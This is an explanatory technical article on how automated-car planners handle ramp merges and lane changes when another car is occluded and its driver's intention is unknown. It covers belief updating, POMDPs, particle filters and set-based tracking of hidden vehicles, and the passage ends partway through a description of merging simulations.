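# Planning lane changes and merges when another car is occluded and its driver's intentions are hidden

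## The merging problem and its two unknowns

An automated car drives by repeating a short cycle. Its sensors measure the surroundings, its software estimates where other road users are and what they will do next, and a program called the planner picks the car's next movement. Merging from a ramp and changing lanes are hard for a planner because the car has to enter a space that other drivers are using or about to use. Researchers call the automated car under discussion the ego vehicle.

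Sensors often can't detect two of the things an automated car's planner needs to know. A truck, a building or the road itself may block the line of sight to another car, which is called occlusion. No sensor measures a driver's intention, such as to yield, hold speed or change lanes. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with respect to Uncertainties and Incomplete Knowledge* (Schörner, 2025), a dissertation from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, reviews the sources of uncertainty in automated driving and singles out these two because software can only infer them from context.

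For a long time, researchers mostly studied occluded cars and drivers' hidden intentions separately. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, sorted earlier work into papers on occluded cars and papers on drivers' internal states. Schörner has since addressed both, though he built his occlusion-aware manoeuvre planner for intersections.

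### A ramp, a truck and a gap

On a motorway where traffic keeps to the right, the ego vehicle is starting the last 200 metres of an entry ramp, which run beside the right-hand lane. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), it will reach the end in eight seconds. A truck in the target lane has its cab level with the ego vehicle. The obvious plan is to drop back a little and enter behind the trailer.

A car may already be there. It could be following the truck closely, with one front corner showing past the trailer. Or it could be one lane further over, completely out of sight, with a driver who also means to pull in behind the truck.

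The most basic unknown is whether the occluded car exists. If it does, its position, speed and size all matter. A visible corner may belong to a small hatchback or to a van towing a trailer. Even a partly visible car is hard to measure accurately. Schörner points out that as objects pass one another, the changing viewing angles lead to wrong estimates of size, shape and position, and therefore of speed.

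The other driver's internal state is also unknown. In *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms*, Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2020) sorted 200 models of driver behaviour and separated a car's physical state from its driver's internal state, which includes both intentions for the immediate future and traits such as skill, preferences and driving style. Whether a driver means to let a merging car in is a matter of intention, which traits help to explain. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) describes aggressive drivers who tend to proceed and cautious ones who tend to yield. *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) assumes that some drivers try to open a gap and that distracted ones do not react to the ego vehicle. Over a few seconds of steady driving, a distracted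 driver looks much like an attentive one who has decided not to yield.

More evidence can reduce the uncertainty about all of these unknowns. Sunberg and Kochenderfer call this kind of uncertainty epistemic, as opposed to aleatory uncertainty, which no amount of knowledge removes.

### How merging differs from crossing

At an intersection with a blocked view, the ego vehicle can usually stop at the line. The obstruction is often a building or a parked car, so creeping forward steadily opens the view. The cars' paths cross in one small area, and the conflict ends once the ego vehicle has cleared it.

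Results from intersections carry over only in part to the ramp merge. Here the cars travel the same way, and the conflict continues after the manoeuvre because the ego vehicle ends up directly in front of the other car. The truck's blind area also moves with it, so a car that matches the truck's speed can stay hidden for as long as the ego vehicle keeps pace too. Meanwhile, the gap behind the trailer may be closing. A car 30 metres back and 3 metres per second faster than the truck will close it in ten seconds, and the ego vehicle has only eight seconds on the ramp.

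The drivers also react to each other. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2023) gives an example from recorded highway traffic in which a merging car was ahead of the car it was about to join but much slower. The merging driver accelerated, and the other driver braked, then stopped braking once the order was settled. Both drivers used their speed to show what they meant to do.

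The same study used data from nine pairs of people in a driving simulator with a view from above. Both cars were visible, nobody could steer, and the two roads met at a single point. In every trial, the cars would have collided if neither driver had changed speed, and the participants could communicate only through the motion of their cars. Of 990 trials, 28 ended in a collision. The task was too simple to infer much about real motorways from this figure, but the collisions show that two people with a full view can misread each other.

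Occlusion makes this worse. If the trailer blocks the ego vehicle's view of the other driver, it probably blocks his view of the ego vehicle too. He cannot yield to a car he has not seen, and in that case his steady speed doesn't indicate how willing he would be to yield.

### How a single forecast loses the danger

Most automated cars process information in a chain, usually in the order Schörner describes. Sensors deliver raw measurements. A perception stage detects objects and tracks them by linking successive measurements of the same object. An environment model combines the tracks with a map, a prediction stage forecasts how the scene will develop, and planning stages choose a manoeuvre and then an exact path. Schörner argues that prediction and planning should happen together because the ego vehicle and the other vehicles affect each other's behaviour, but this takes so much computation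 that in practice they often run one after the other.

Information lost at an early stage stays missing unless a later stage makes up for it. If the tracker follows a car until the truck hides it, then gives it a new identity when it reappears, the later stages treat it as two cars, one that vanished and one that came from nowhere. If the tracker never registers the car, even an accurate prediction stage cannot forecast its motion. One remedy is to record explicitly what is unknown. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri, 2026) divides the space around the planning vehicle into parts seen to be free, parts seen to be occupied, and parts that remain unresolved, which are the only places a hidden car can be.

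A forecast can also leave out the danger from a car that the tracker has found. Suppose the car with one visible corner has an 80% chance of dropping back, which would leave it 25 metres behind the ego vehicle at the moment of entry, and a 20% chance of closing up, which would put it alongside. The most likely forecast is 25 metres of room, and the average forecast is 20 metres. Both seem safe, so a planner that uses either number alone will merge despite the 20% chance that the other car is alongside. Brown and colleagues call the most likely forecast a point estimate, which gives one behaviour a probability of 1 and ignores the rest. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), a paper on learned prediction models, argues more generally that an average can fall between the real possibilities and match none of them, and that a harmless-looking average can conceal a rare but disastrous outcome.

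The alternative is to work out the cost of a plan under each possible behaviour and weight it by probability:

$$E[C] = \sum_k P(k)\,E[C \mid k]$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the plan and $k$ indexes the possible behaviours. If a collision costs 1,000 units and waiting for another gap costs 10, merging has an expected cost of 200 in this example, so waiting is better.

Some planners also guard against behaviours they consider unlikely. *CogDrive* (2025) computes a short-term path meant to be safe under all the predicted behaviours, not only the most probable one. In *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss a driver who may or may not cut in on a highway. They argue that a planner must keep a response ready for both outcomes until the driver commits to one, regardless of which is likelier. In practice, they suggest treating the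 outcome as settled once its probability passes a threshold, for example 95%. This rule depends on accurate probabilities, and even with them, a car just over the 95% threshold will do the opposite of what was predicted about one time in twenty.

### Belief and Bayes' rule

To account for both unknowns, a planner needs to keep updating a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state of the scene, given everything the car has done and measured so far. One such state is that there is no car behind the truck. Another is that a car 15 metres behind the trailer is travelling 2 metres per second faster and its driver will not yield.

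Bayes' rule says how to update the belief after each action and measurement. In the notation of Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, it reads:

$$b'(s') = \frac{P(o' \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{\eta}$$

The old belief $b(s)$ gives the probability of each earlier state $s$. The sum moves those probabilities forward in time, allowing for the ego vehicle's action $a$ and for the ways the other cars may have moved. Multiplying by $P(o' \mid s', a)$ then gives more weight to the states $s'$ that would have made the new measurement $o'$ likely. Dividing by $\eta$, the overall probability of the measurement, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

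Suppose traffic density suggests a 30% chance that a car is somewhere in the area hidden by the truck. The ego vehicle slows, half of that area comes into view, and the revealed half is empty. If the car was equally likely to be anywhere in the area, the chance of seeing nothing would be 50% with a car present and 100% without one. The new probability of a car is 0.3 × 0.5 divided by (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1), or about 18%. This calculation leaves out motion, but the sum in the full rule accounts for a car that moves from one part of the hidden area to another while the view is changing.

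The same arithmetic works for intentions. A planner might start at even odds that a visible driver will yield, and then observe him slowing down. If 60% of yielding drivers would slow at this point and 10% of the others would, the probability that he is yielding rises to about 86%. These two percentages come from a driver model, a rule or learned function that predicts a driver's motion from the traffic around him and his hidden traits. If the model is wrong, the planner can become confident in a wrong belief. In the simulator study, one driver sometimes braked briefly before speeding up and going first. Brown and colleagues also note that methods that update step by step can be slow to discount old evidence when a driver suddenly changes his mind.

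With many cars and continuous positions, computing the exact sum takes too long. Planners often approximate it with a particle filter, which represents the belief as many weighted guesses.

### The merge as a POMDP

The car must use its belief about the scene to choose an action. The usual framework for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which models step-by-step decisions when the true state is only partly observed. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

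Sunberg and Kochenderfer wrote out such a model for a simulated four-lane freeway on which the ego vehicle had to move from the rightmost lane to the leftmost within a set distance. Every car's position was visible and only the drivers' traits were hidden. The table shows their version alongside what the ramp scene would add.

| Element | Freeway lane changes, all cars visible | What the ramp scene adds |
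|---|---|---|
| States | Position and velocity of each car, and each driver's traits | Whether there is a hidden car, where it is, and how fast and long it is |
| Actions | Speed up, slow down, move sideways | The same actions, which now also change what the sensors can see |
| Transitions | Driver models with some random noise | A hidden car may pull in behind the truck, and the blind area moves |
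| Observations | Exact positions and velocities, nothing about traits | One corner of a car, or nothing at all |
| Rewards | A gain for reaching the target lane in time, a penalty if any car has to brake hard | The same, with the end of the ramp as the limit |

The planner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each belief, with the highest expected total reward:

$$E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

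$R$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An exact solution is infeasible to compute for a scene of realistic size, so planners use approximate ones.

Unlike a simple weighing of forecasts, this framework puts a value on gathering information. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with a standard puzzle in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points, opening the wrong one carries a penalty of 100, and listening carries a penalty of 1 and gives the correct answer 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the more promising door still loses 6.5 points on average. After two answers that agree, the probability of being right is about 97%, and opening that door gains 6.7 points on average. On the ramp, easing off for a second to look past the trailer serves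 the same purpose as listening, but the car uses up some of the remaining ramp while it does so.

Several papers model merging as a POMDP, including *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior* (2022). The uncertainty they model is often narrower than in the scene above. In *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023), for example, it comes from other drivers' behaviour and noisy sensors. The 2021 forced-merge paper states that conventional POMDP methods typically consider one interacting vehicle at a time to keep the number of states manageable. The ramp scene has at least two, the truck and whatever is behind it.

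Such models have also included occlusion. Lauri and colleagues describe an earlier speed planner for a car merging into traffic at a T-junction, in which the observation for a blocked vehicle is simply "hidden."

### Unsafe merging and overcautious stopping

If the planner treats the blind area as empty, or takes the most likely forecast as fact, it may merge into an occupied space or force another driver to brake hard. But if it treats every possible danger as real, it may never go. Tan and colleagues say it is unsafe to assume that hidden space is free, but that assuming every blind spot holds a car makes driving needlessly conservative. Schörner warns that a car that expects hidden traffic anywhere and at any time might not move at all.

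The second failure is overcautious stopping, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) used the term for robots among pedestrians. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary movements.

With the penalties used earlier, 1,000 for a collision and 10 for waiting, merging from a ramp is the better choice only if the chance of a collision is below 1%. A planner that cannot rule out a hidden car to that standard will wait, then face the same decision when the next truck blocks its view. Planning against a car's reachable set, meaning every state it could be in under stated limits on speed and acceleration, is stricter still because it ignores probability. Sunberg and Kochenderfer consider an absolute guarantee of safety unattainable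 in many cases because another driver can deliberately force a collision. They aim to make unsafe situations as rare as possible without losing too much time.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer note that driving far more cautiously than people do can be unsafe. For example, a car that waits at the end of a ramp may have to merge from a standstill. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 seconds to reach 25 metres per second, and traffic already moving at that speed gains 156 metres on it in that time. A planner that rejected a doubtful 30-metre gap when the car was at full speed now needs a gap about five times as long, or a driver behind who is willing to brake.

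## Tracking where an unseen car can be

A hidden car has to fit into the space that the sensors cannot reach, and it must have driven there from somewhere. Tracking software uses these two facts to narrow down where the car could be, in a loop that runs many times a second.

### From lines of sight to possible cars

The software first traces straight lines outward from each sensor until they hit something or reach the sensor's maximum range. This produces a visibility map with the three kinds of space that Tan and colleagues distinguish: free where the lines pass, occupied where they hit something, and unseen beyond the ends of the lines. A digital road map shows which unseen areas are lanes.

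The tracker then places possible cars in the unseen lanes, moves them forward to the time of the next measurement, and redraws the visibility map. Finally, it uses negative evidence, the absence of a car where one would have been visible, to delete the possible cars that this rules out.

Some planners skip the deletion and instead put a phantom vehicle, a hypothetical car that the planner must allow for, at the edge of whatever is currently unseen. The phantom can have any speed up to the limit. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* (Trentin, Medina-Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined phantom vehicles with a memory of earlier views. In one of its simulations, the ego vehicle came up behind a stopped car on a two-lane road and could overtake only by using the oncoming lane. A planner that ignored unseen space pulled out and hit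 a car it had not been able to see. With phantom vehicles, the ego vehicle slowed almost to a halt and drove on once the car in front moved off. For the rest of the trip, it drove more slowly than a simulated car that could see everything, because it had to allow for a phantom at the far end of its view.

A missing detection is weaker evidence that a space is empty when something may be blocking the sensor's view. Motro and Ghosh (2018), in *Measurement-wise Occlusion in Multi-object Tracking*, illustrate this with a two-by-two grid. One object is known to be in the front row, on either the left or the right. The back row has a 50% chance of containing a second object, and the sensor misses visible objects 25% of the time. If the front object couldn't block the view, detecting nothing in the back row would lower the probability of an object there to 20%. If the front object hides whatever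 is directly behind it, the probability falls only to 5/13, or about 38%. A tracker that treats every missing detection as if the view were clear will therefore underestimate the probability that a hidden car is present.

### A car seen and then lost

A hidden car is easiest to track if the sensors saw it before it disappeared, because the tracker starts with its position and speed. Even so, ordinary trackers used to lose such cars quickly. Galceran, Olson and Eustice (2015) found in *Augmented Vehicle Tracking under Occlusions for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving* that the tracker on their test car lost objects less than a second after an occlusion began. To address this, they used a driver model to keep moving the lost car's estimated position along the road map. The model assumes that the car follows its lane and adapts its speed to the car in front.

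A lost car may do several different things, so they kept one hypothesis for each:

$$\hat p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, p_j(x)$$

Each $p_j$ is a bell-shaped distribution over the car's position, heading and speed under one hypothesis, such as a particular lane. No measurements favour any of the $M$ hypotheses, so each weight $w_j$ is $1/M$. When a car comes into view, the tracker compares it with every hypothesis using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the smallest divergence is low enough, the tracker treats the new car as the lost one.

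In a highway simulation by Galceran and colleagues that resembles the ramp scene, a large vehicle in the next lane hid a car that the ego vehicle had been tracking. The tracker set up three hypotheses, one for each lane, and matched the car correctly when it reappeared, although it had changed lanes while hidden. This was a single demonstration. To measure accuracy, they recorded 32 trajectories on a university campus and discarded the measurements from the middle 60% of each. After 20 seconds without measurements, the average error was still under 6 metres, but all 32 cars had stayed in their lanes.

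They also checked how often such errors would lead to a wrong match by simulating nine cars passing through an occlusion together and adding random errors to the estimated positions. Matching got worse once the typical error exceeded about 3 metres, and at 6 metres one match in five was wrong. A wrong match can matter in a merge even if every position is right, because the planner may have learned that one driver tends to yield and then apply that to the driver behind him.

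A hand-written driver model is limited by the accuracy of its rules. The simplest trackers use only kinematics, assuming for example that a car keeps its speed or its acceleration. *Generic Vehicle Tracking Framework Capable of Handling Occlusions Based on Modified Mixture Particle Filter* (Li, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2018) replaces these assumptions with behaviour learned from recorded traffic on a Los Angeles freeway. Its filter represents each vehicle by a cluster of particles. At every step, the learned model moves each particle according to its surroundings, such as the gap to the car ahead. Each new measurement then updates the particles' weights, unless the vehicle is completely hidden, in which case the particles keep moving without an update.

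Li and colleagues tested ten seconds of complete occlusion for cars keeping to their lane. None of the models tracked position and speed precisely, but the learned model correctly predicted that the car would slow down as the gap ahead closed and speed up as it opened, which a constant-speed model cannot do. They tested only partial occlusion for lane changes because they thought a car was unlikely to stay completely hidden for long while changing lanes. However, a car that pulls in behind the truck from the far lane could stay completely hidden for a long time.

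More recent planners build this memory into the visibility map. When a car disappears from view, Trentin and colleagues add its predicted position to the unseen area, so the map still includes a possible car there even if the geometry alone would have missed it.

### A car seen only in part

When a tracker can see only a corner of a car, it cannot determine the car's length or heading, and its estimate of the car's speed is also distorted. Suppose a car overtaking on the far side of the truck emerges front first, and the tracker takes the middle of the visible part as the car's position. If the visible part grows from 1 metre to 3 metres in one second, its middle moves back by 1 metre relative to the front bumper, so the tracker underestimates the car's speed by 1 metre per second.

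Heading is even harder to estimate. A car travelling at 25 metres per second and drifting sideways at 1 metre per second, as in an ordinary lane change, points only about 2.3 degrees away from the lane. If the sensor detects 1 metre of the car's side and misplaces one end by 5 centimetres, the heading is off by almost 3 degrees. That is enough to hide a lane change or make a car that is keeping its lane appear to be changing lanes. With 4.5 metres of the side in view, the same mistake changes the heading by only 0.6 degrees.

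Occlusion experiments have tended to simplify partial occlusion. Trentin and colleagues counted partly visible vehicles as fully visible. Li and colleagues simulated partial occlusion by making the measurements very noisy, and in their lane-change tests they assumed that every car pointed straight along the road. Neither set-up tests whether a tracker can judge how long a partly hidden car is or whether it has started to turn.

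The detector may also miss the car. Camera software often detects the same object several times and discards overlapping detections as duplicates. Motro and Ghosh point out that this can also discard the detection of a second object close to the first. In a street scene they show, one detector found a partly hidden pedestrian but also reported objects that were not there, while a more precise detector missed the pedestrian.

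When only the corner of a vehicle is visible, a cautious planner can mark that corner as occupied and leave the space behind it marked as unseen. The planner then doesn't have to estimate the vehicle's length until more of the vehicle comes into view.

### A car never seen

If the sensors have never detected a car, the tracker has nothing to extrapolate from. It has to start from the unseen lanes and can represent the possible cars there as either weighted samples or bounded sets.

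In *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2019) sampled thousands of particles along the unseen lanes, each with a random position and speed between 0 and 12 metres per second. They then moved every particle ahead at constant speed for 1.5 seconds. The planner chose an acceleration that kept the ego vehicle away from places where many particles ended up, while trying to hold the desired speed.

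Yu and colleagues simulated left turns across traffic on the layouts of 73 real intersections, with buildings added to block the view and five other vehicles in each run. The median collision rate across the intersections was 5.40% for a planner that considered only visible cars and 1.45% for one that also used particles to represent possible hidden cars. But the second planner drew new particles from the current view at each step and kept no record of earlier ones, so it would again treat as possible a fast car that should have emerged two seconds earlier.

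Wang, Burger and Stiller (2021), in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, used sets and kept the history. They drew a chart of every position and speed that a hidden car could have, and divided it into small rectangles, 0.2 metres by 1 metre per second. Between measurements, each rectangle grows to include everything a car could do within its limits. For a maximum acceleration $a$ and a time step $t$, its upper edges become

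$$v'_{\max} = v_{\max} + a t, \qquad s'_{\max} = s_{\max} + v_{\max} t + \tfrac{1}{2} a t^2$$

with speed capped at the assumed limit. The lower edges move in the same way under maximum braking. The tracker then splits the grown rectangles, merges those that overlap so that their number stays manageable, and deletes any rectangle with a position that is now in view.

To check that the sets were wide enough, Wang and colleagues released 1,000 simulated cars with random accelerations into the hidden areas. The sets covered all the cars that stayed hidden. On a three-lane road, the sets excluded faster hidden cars as the ego vehicle passed a slower car, and excluded slower ones when a faster car passed the ego vehicle. In another simulation, the ego vehicle joined a main street from a side road while a fixed obstacle blocked its view. After about 3.5 seconds, the sets contained almost no possible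 cars, and the ego vehicle braked less than it did with a planner that assumed the worst case at every step.

Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Foresee the Unseen*, dealt with shape instead of speed. They tracked all the points in a lane that any part of a hidden road user could occupy, whatever its size or orientation. The update is short:

$$H_t = R(H_{t-1}) \setminus F_t$$

$H$ is the set of possibly occupied points, $R$ extends it to every point that a road user could have reached since the last measurement, and $F$ is the area now seen to be free. Under these assumptions, no hidden car can be outside the set, because it must have come from the earlier set and cannot be in the free area. However, the planner also has to allow for arbitrarily small obstacles. *Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) simulated the method in a left turn at an intersection.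 A planner without memory stopped completely because a car might have been behind a passing vehicle. The planner with memory ruled that out and only slowed down, because a building still blocked its view.

### What an empty stretch of lane rules out

In a small example of the deletion with a moving blind area, the ego vehicle and the truck are both travelling at 22 metres per second, and the truck hides 30 metres of the lane beyond it. The sensors cover that lane ahead of and behind the blind stretch. At first, a hidden car could have any speed up to an assumed maximum of 36 metres per second (130 km/h).

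Five seconds later, the lane ahead of the blind stretch is still empty and no car has entered from behind. A car doing a steady 30 metres per second would have gained 40 metres on the truck, so it would have come out at the front wherever it had started. Any car that is still hidden has gained at most 30 metres in five seconds, or 6 metres per second, so its speed is at most 28 metres per second. If it is now 12 metres from the rear end of the stretch, it has gained at most 12 metres, and its speed is at most 24.4 metres per second.

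Drivers do not hold a steady speed, however. A driver could have hung back near the rear end and then accelerated. For a blind stretch of length $L$, watched for a time $T$, and a maximum acceleration $a$, the most by which a hidden car's speed can exceed the truck's is

$$u_{\max} = \frac{L}{T} + \frac{aT}{2} \quad \text{for } T \le \sqrt{2L/a}, \qquad u_{\max} = \sqrt{2aL} \quad \text{after that}$$

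With an acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, this gives 11 metres per second after five seconds, so the hidden car could be travelling at up to 33 metres per second. Watching for longer hardly lowers this bound, which stops falling after about 5.5 seconds. A shorter blind stretch lowers it much more. If the truck hid only 10 metres, the bound would settle at about 28 metres per second.

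The calculation also depends on seeing both ends of the hidden stretch. If the rear end is out of view, a fast car may have just entered. Wang and colleagues account for this by assuming at every step that new cars could enter from the unseen end at any speed up to the limit. On the ramp, a second truck close behind the first could create the same problem.

### What samples and sets can miss

A bounded set has to include the driver who hangs back and then accelerates, however unlikely his behavior is. Samples with a realistic driver model would give him a small weight, which is more informative, but the planner might accept the risk and he might turn out to be there. A finite number of samples may also contain none that match a rare combination of position and speed. The particles of Yu and colleagues could not accelerate, and none was faster than the fastest car in their simulation, so the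 tests could not show what happens when a real driver exceeds the assumed limit.

A set-based tracker can miss a car that breaks its assumptions, such as one that reverses or drives faster than the assumed maximum. In *Share the Unseen*, Nyberg and colleagues allowed for some speeding by setting that maximum at 120% of the speed limit. Hidden lane changes may be a bigger problem for merging. Wang and colleagues assumed that cars follow the centre of their lane, and *Share the Unseen* keeps a separate set for each lane and allows movement only within that lane. A driver who moves from the far lane into the space behind the truck would break both assumptions, and the tracker could miss the car unless it also let possible cars cross from one lane's set to the next.

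Perception errors also do more harm to a set-based tracker than to a particle filter. If the sensors wrongly report a stretch of lane as free, a set-based tracker rules out the car that is actually there and does not restore it until the sensors detect it. A particle filter that allows for missed detections, like the one-in-four failures in the four-square example, would lower the car's probability without removing it. In *Share the Unseen*, Nyberg and colleagues recommend a safety margin on the measured distances, so that the tracker counts a point as free only when there is no doubt. Theunisse (2024) studied the problem in *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties* because a recent method had been shown to help only in simulations with perfect perception. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026)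 still assumes that the ego vehicle correctly detects everything in its line of sight, and leaves a slightly reduced field of view to future work.

### Speed bounds on the motorway

Most of these experiments took place at town speeds. On a motorway, allowing for a hidden car at any speed requires a much larger gap. Suppose another car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle and blocks its view of the lane. At 25 metres per second, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle needs 52 metres to stop. A tracker that stores only positions doesn't record how fast a hidden car must have been going to get there, so the planner has to leave the full 52 metres in case the car is stationary. If the tracker can show that any hidden car is doing at least 20 metres per second, that car would need at least 33 metres to stop under the same braking, so a gap of 19 metres is enough, ignoring reaction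 time.

In *Highway-Driving with Safe Velocity Bounds on Occluded Traffic*, Nyberg, van Haastregt and Tumova (2024) used reachability analysis, the computation of reachable sets, to find safe bounds on the speeds of hidden traffic. They argued that automated cars need a method that is safe around occlusions without being overly cautious, especially when they share fast roads with human drivers.

In tests on 230 cut-ins from highD, a collection of traffic recorded on German motorways, the method let the ego vehicle drive faster than the best existing methods for handling occlusion in more than 60% of cases (about 140), without giving up safety. *Occlusion-Aware Autonomous Highway Driving*, a thesis on a similar method, helps explain why no gain in speed was reported in the rest. Its method could not always establish a speed bound, and the ego vehicle still braked excessively at times. The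 thesis also used recorded cut-ins and found speeds up to 18 km/h higher than with existing methods. It proves that the planned paths avoid any hidden traffic that keeps to the assumed limits.

These results are the closest match to the ramp's speeds, but they come from a different task. The ego vehicle could travel faster around a cut-in, but none of the tests covered whether it should enter a gap itself. Because the other drivers were recorded, the data also cannot show how they would have reacted to the ego vehicle's higher speed.

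Speed bounds have not become standard since. Nyberg's doctoral thesis, *Mind the Unknown* (2025), included them to keep worst-case assumptions from causing excessive braking at high speed. But the 2026 planner by Nyberg and colleagues, tested in simulation on a single lane running over a crest, went back to tracking only positions and allowed hidden cars the full range of speeds.

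## Estimating a driver's intention with a particle filter

Even if a car's position is known, the planner can infer whether the driver will make room only from how the car moves. A particle filter can make this inference much as it tracks position, except that each particle also includes a guess about the driver.

*Model-based estimation of driver intentions using particle filtering* (Lidström and Larsson, 2008) used a particle filter to predict which way drivers would turn at an intersection, and tested it on trajectories from video footage. Other methods don't use particles. For ramp merges, *Intention Estimation For Ramp Merging Control In Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Dolan and Litkouhi, 2017) used a probabilistic graphical model, a network of linked probabilities, and learned from real trajectories how drivers' hidden intentions change over time.

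In *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022) reduced the driver's hidden state to a single number, which makes the filter easy to follow. This cooperation level, $c$, ranges from 0 for a driver who ignores merging cars to 1 for one who readily makes room. It is a lasting trait, while the driver's intention to yield at a given moment depends on $c$ and on the cars' positions and speeds.

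### Two driver models

The filter needs a driver model that predicts different movements for different values of $c$. Kruse and colleagues started with the Intelligent Driver Model, a widely used formula for how a driver follows the car ahead:

$$\dot v = a_{\max}\left(1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_{\text{des}}}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{d_{\text{des}}}{d}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $v_{\text{des}}$ the speed he would like, $d$ the distance to the car ahead and $d_{\text{des}}$ the distance he wants. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and he accelerates until he reaches his preferred speed. As the gap shrinks, the last term grows and he brakes. The distance he wants is

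$$d_{\text{des}} = d_{\min} + \tau v - \frac{v\,r}{2\sqrt{a_{\max} b}}$$

where $d_{\min}$ is his minimum distance, $\tau$ his minimum time gap, $r$ the speed of the car ahead minus his own, and $a_{\max}$ and $b$ his limits on acceleration and braking. If he is closing in on the car ahead, $r$ is negative and he wants a longer gap.

This formula only covers cars in the driver's own lane. The Cooperative Intelligent Driver Model adds a rule for a car on the ramp. If $T_{\text{ego}}$ and $T_{\text{driver}}$ are the times the two cars need to reach the merge point, the driver yields when

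$$T_{\text{ego}} < c\,T_{\text{driver}}$$

A yielding driver applies the same formula to the ego vehicle's projection, an imaginary car in the driver's lane that is as far from the merge point as the ego vehicle is. A driver who does not yield keeps following the real car ahead. Drivers yield only if the ego vehicle would reach the merge point first. In that case, the most cooperative drivers, with $c = 1$, always yield, and those with $c = 0$ never do.

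Suppose the ego vehicle is 4 seconds from the merge point and the driver is 5 seconds from it. Then only drivers with $c$ above 0.8 yield. If both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, the projection is 25 metres ahead of the driver. Suppose also that the real car ahead of him is 100 metres away at the same speed, his desired speed is 30 metres per second, his desired gap is 40 metres, and his maximum acceleration is 1.25 metres per second squared. According to the formula, he brakes at about 2.6 metres per second squared if he yields and accelerates at about 0.4 if he doesn't. After one second, the two predicted positions are 1.5 metres apart, which is about the size of difference the filter has to detect.

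### From sampled guesses to a belief

The filter of Kruse and colleagues works in five steps, of which the last four repeat with every measurement. Here they are with 1,000 particles:

1. Sample. The filter draws values of $c$ evenly between 0 and 1. About 200 of the 1,000 are above 0.8, so the belief starts with a 20% chance that the driver will yield.
2. Predict. The driver model moves each particle's car forward to the time of the next measurement. The 200 particles above 0.8 brake and the other 800 do not.
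3. Weight. Each particle gets a weight according to how well its predicted position $\hat x_i$ matches the measured position $x$.
4. Resample. The filter draws 1,000 new particles from the old ones, with chances in proportion to their weights, so good guesses multiply and bad ones die out.
5. Add noise. Each particle's $c$ moves by −0.05, 0 or +0.05 at random, without leaving the range from 0 to 1.

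A common choice for the weight is a bell curve, where $\sigma$ is the typical measurement error:

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{(x - \hat x_i)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If $\sigma$ is 1 metre and the car appears exactly where the yielding particles place it, the other particles are off by 1.5 metres. Each of their weights is then lower by a factor of $e^{1.125}$, or 3.08. The 200 yielding particles now have a total relative weight of 616 and the other 800 have a total of 800, which raises the probability of yielding from 20% to 43.5%.

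For simplicity, suppose the dividing line stays at 0.8 and every later measurement also favours yielding by 3.08 to 1. Over the next three measurements, the belief then rises from 43.5% to 70.3%, 88.0% and 95.7%. These figures ignore the noise, which moves some particles across the line at each step and would lower the 43.5% by about two points.

With one measurement a second, the filter would reach the 95.7% just as the ego vehicle arrived at the merge point. Measuring more often has limited benefit. A tenth of a second after the last measurement, the two predictions differ by only 1.5 centimetres, so a single measurement with an error of 1 metre barely helps to distinguish them. The filter needs either much more precise measurements or enough time for the predicted paths to separate.

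### A car that disappears halfway

Suppose the truck hides the car after the first measurement, when the belief is 43.5%. If yielding and unyielding drivers are equally likely to stay hidden, the missing measurement does not change the belief, but the predicted positions keep spreading.

Often they aren't equally likely to stay hidden. A driver who drops back might remain in the truck's blind area with a probability of 0.9, while one who keeps closing up stays there with a probability of only 0.4. The failure to see him is then negative evidence, and Bayes' rule gives

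$$\frac{0.435 \times 0.9}{0.435 \times 0.9 + 0.565 \times 0.4} \approx 63.4\%$$

If the car came into view instead, the belief would fall to about 11%, even before the filter used the car's speed. The two probabilities depend on the truck's position and speed, so the planner must recompute them at each step from the particles' predicted positions and the visibility map. If the truck were elsewhere, a driver who drops back might be the one who comes into view, and staying hidden would then be evidence against yielding.

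### What the merging simulations showed

Kruse and colleagues tested their filter in a commercial driving simulator. The ego vehicle had to merge onto a freeway ahead of another car, and they set the initial speeds so that the two would meet at the merge point. They ran 500 trials for each strategy, half with a fully cooperative driver and half with a fully uncooperative one. They used hard braking as a proxy for danger, which their model records when the two cars come within 15 metres of each other.

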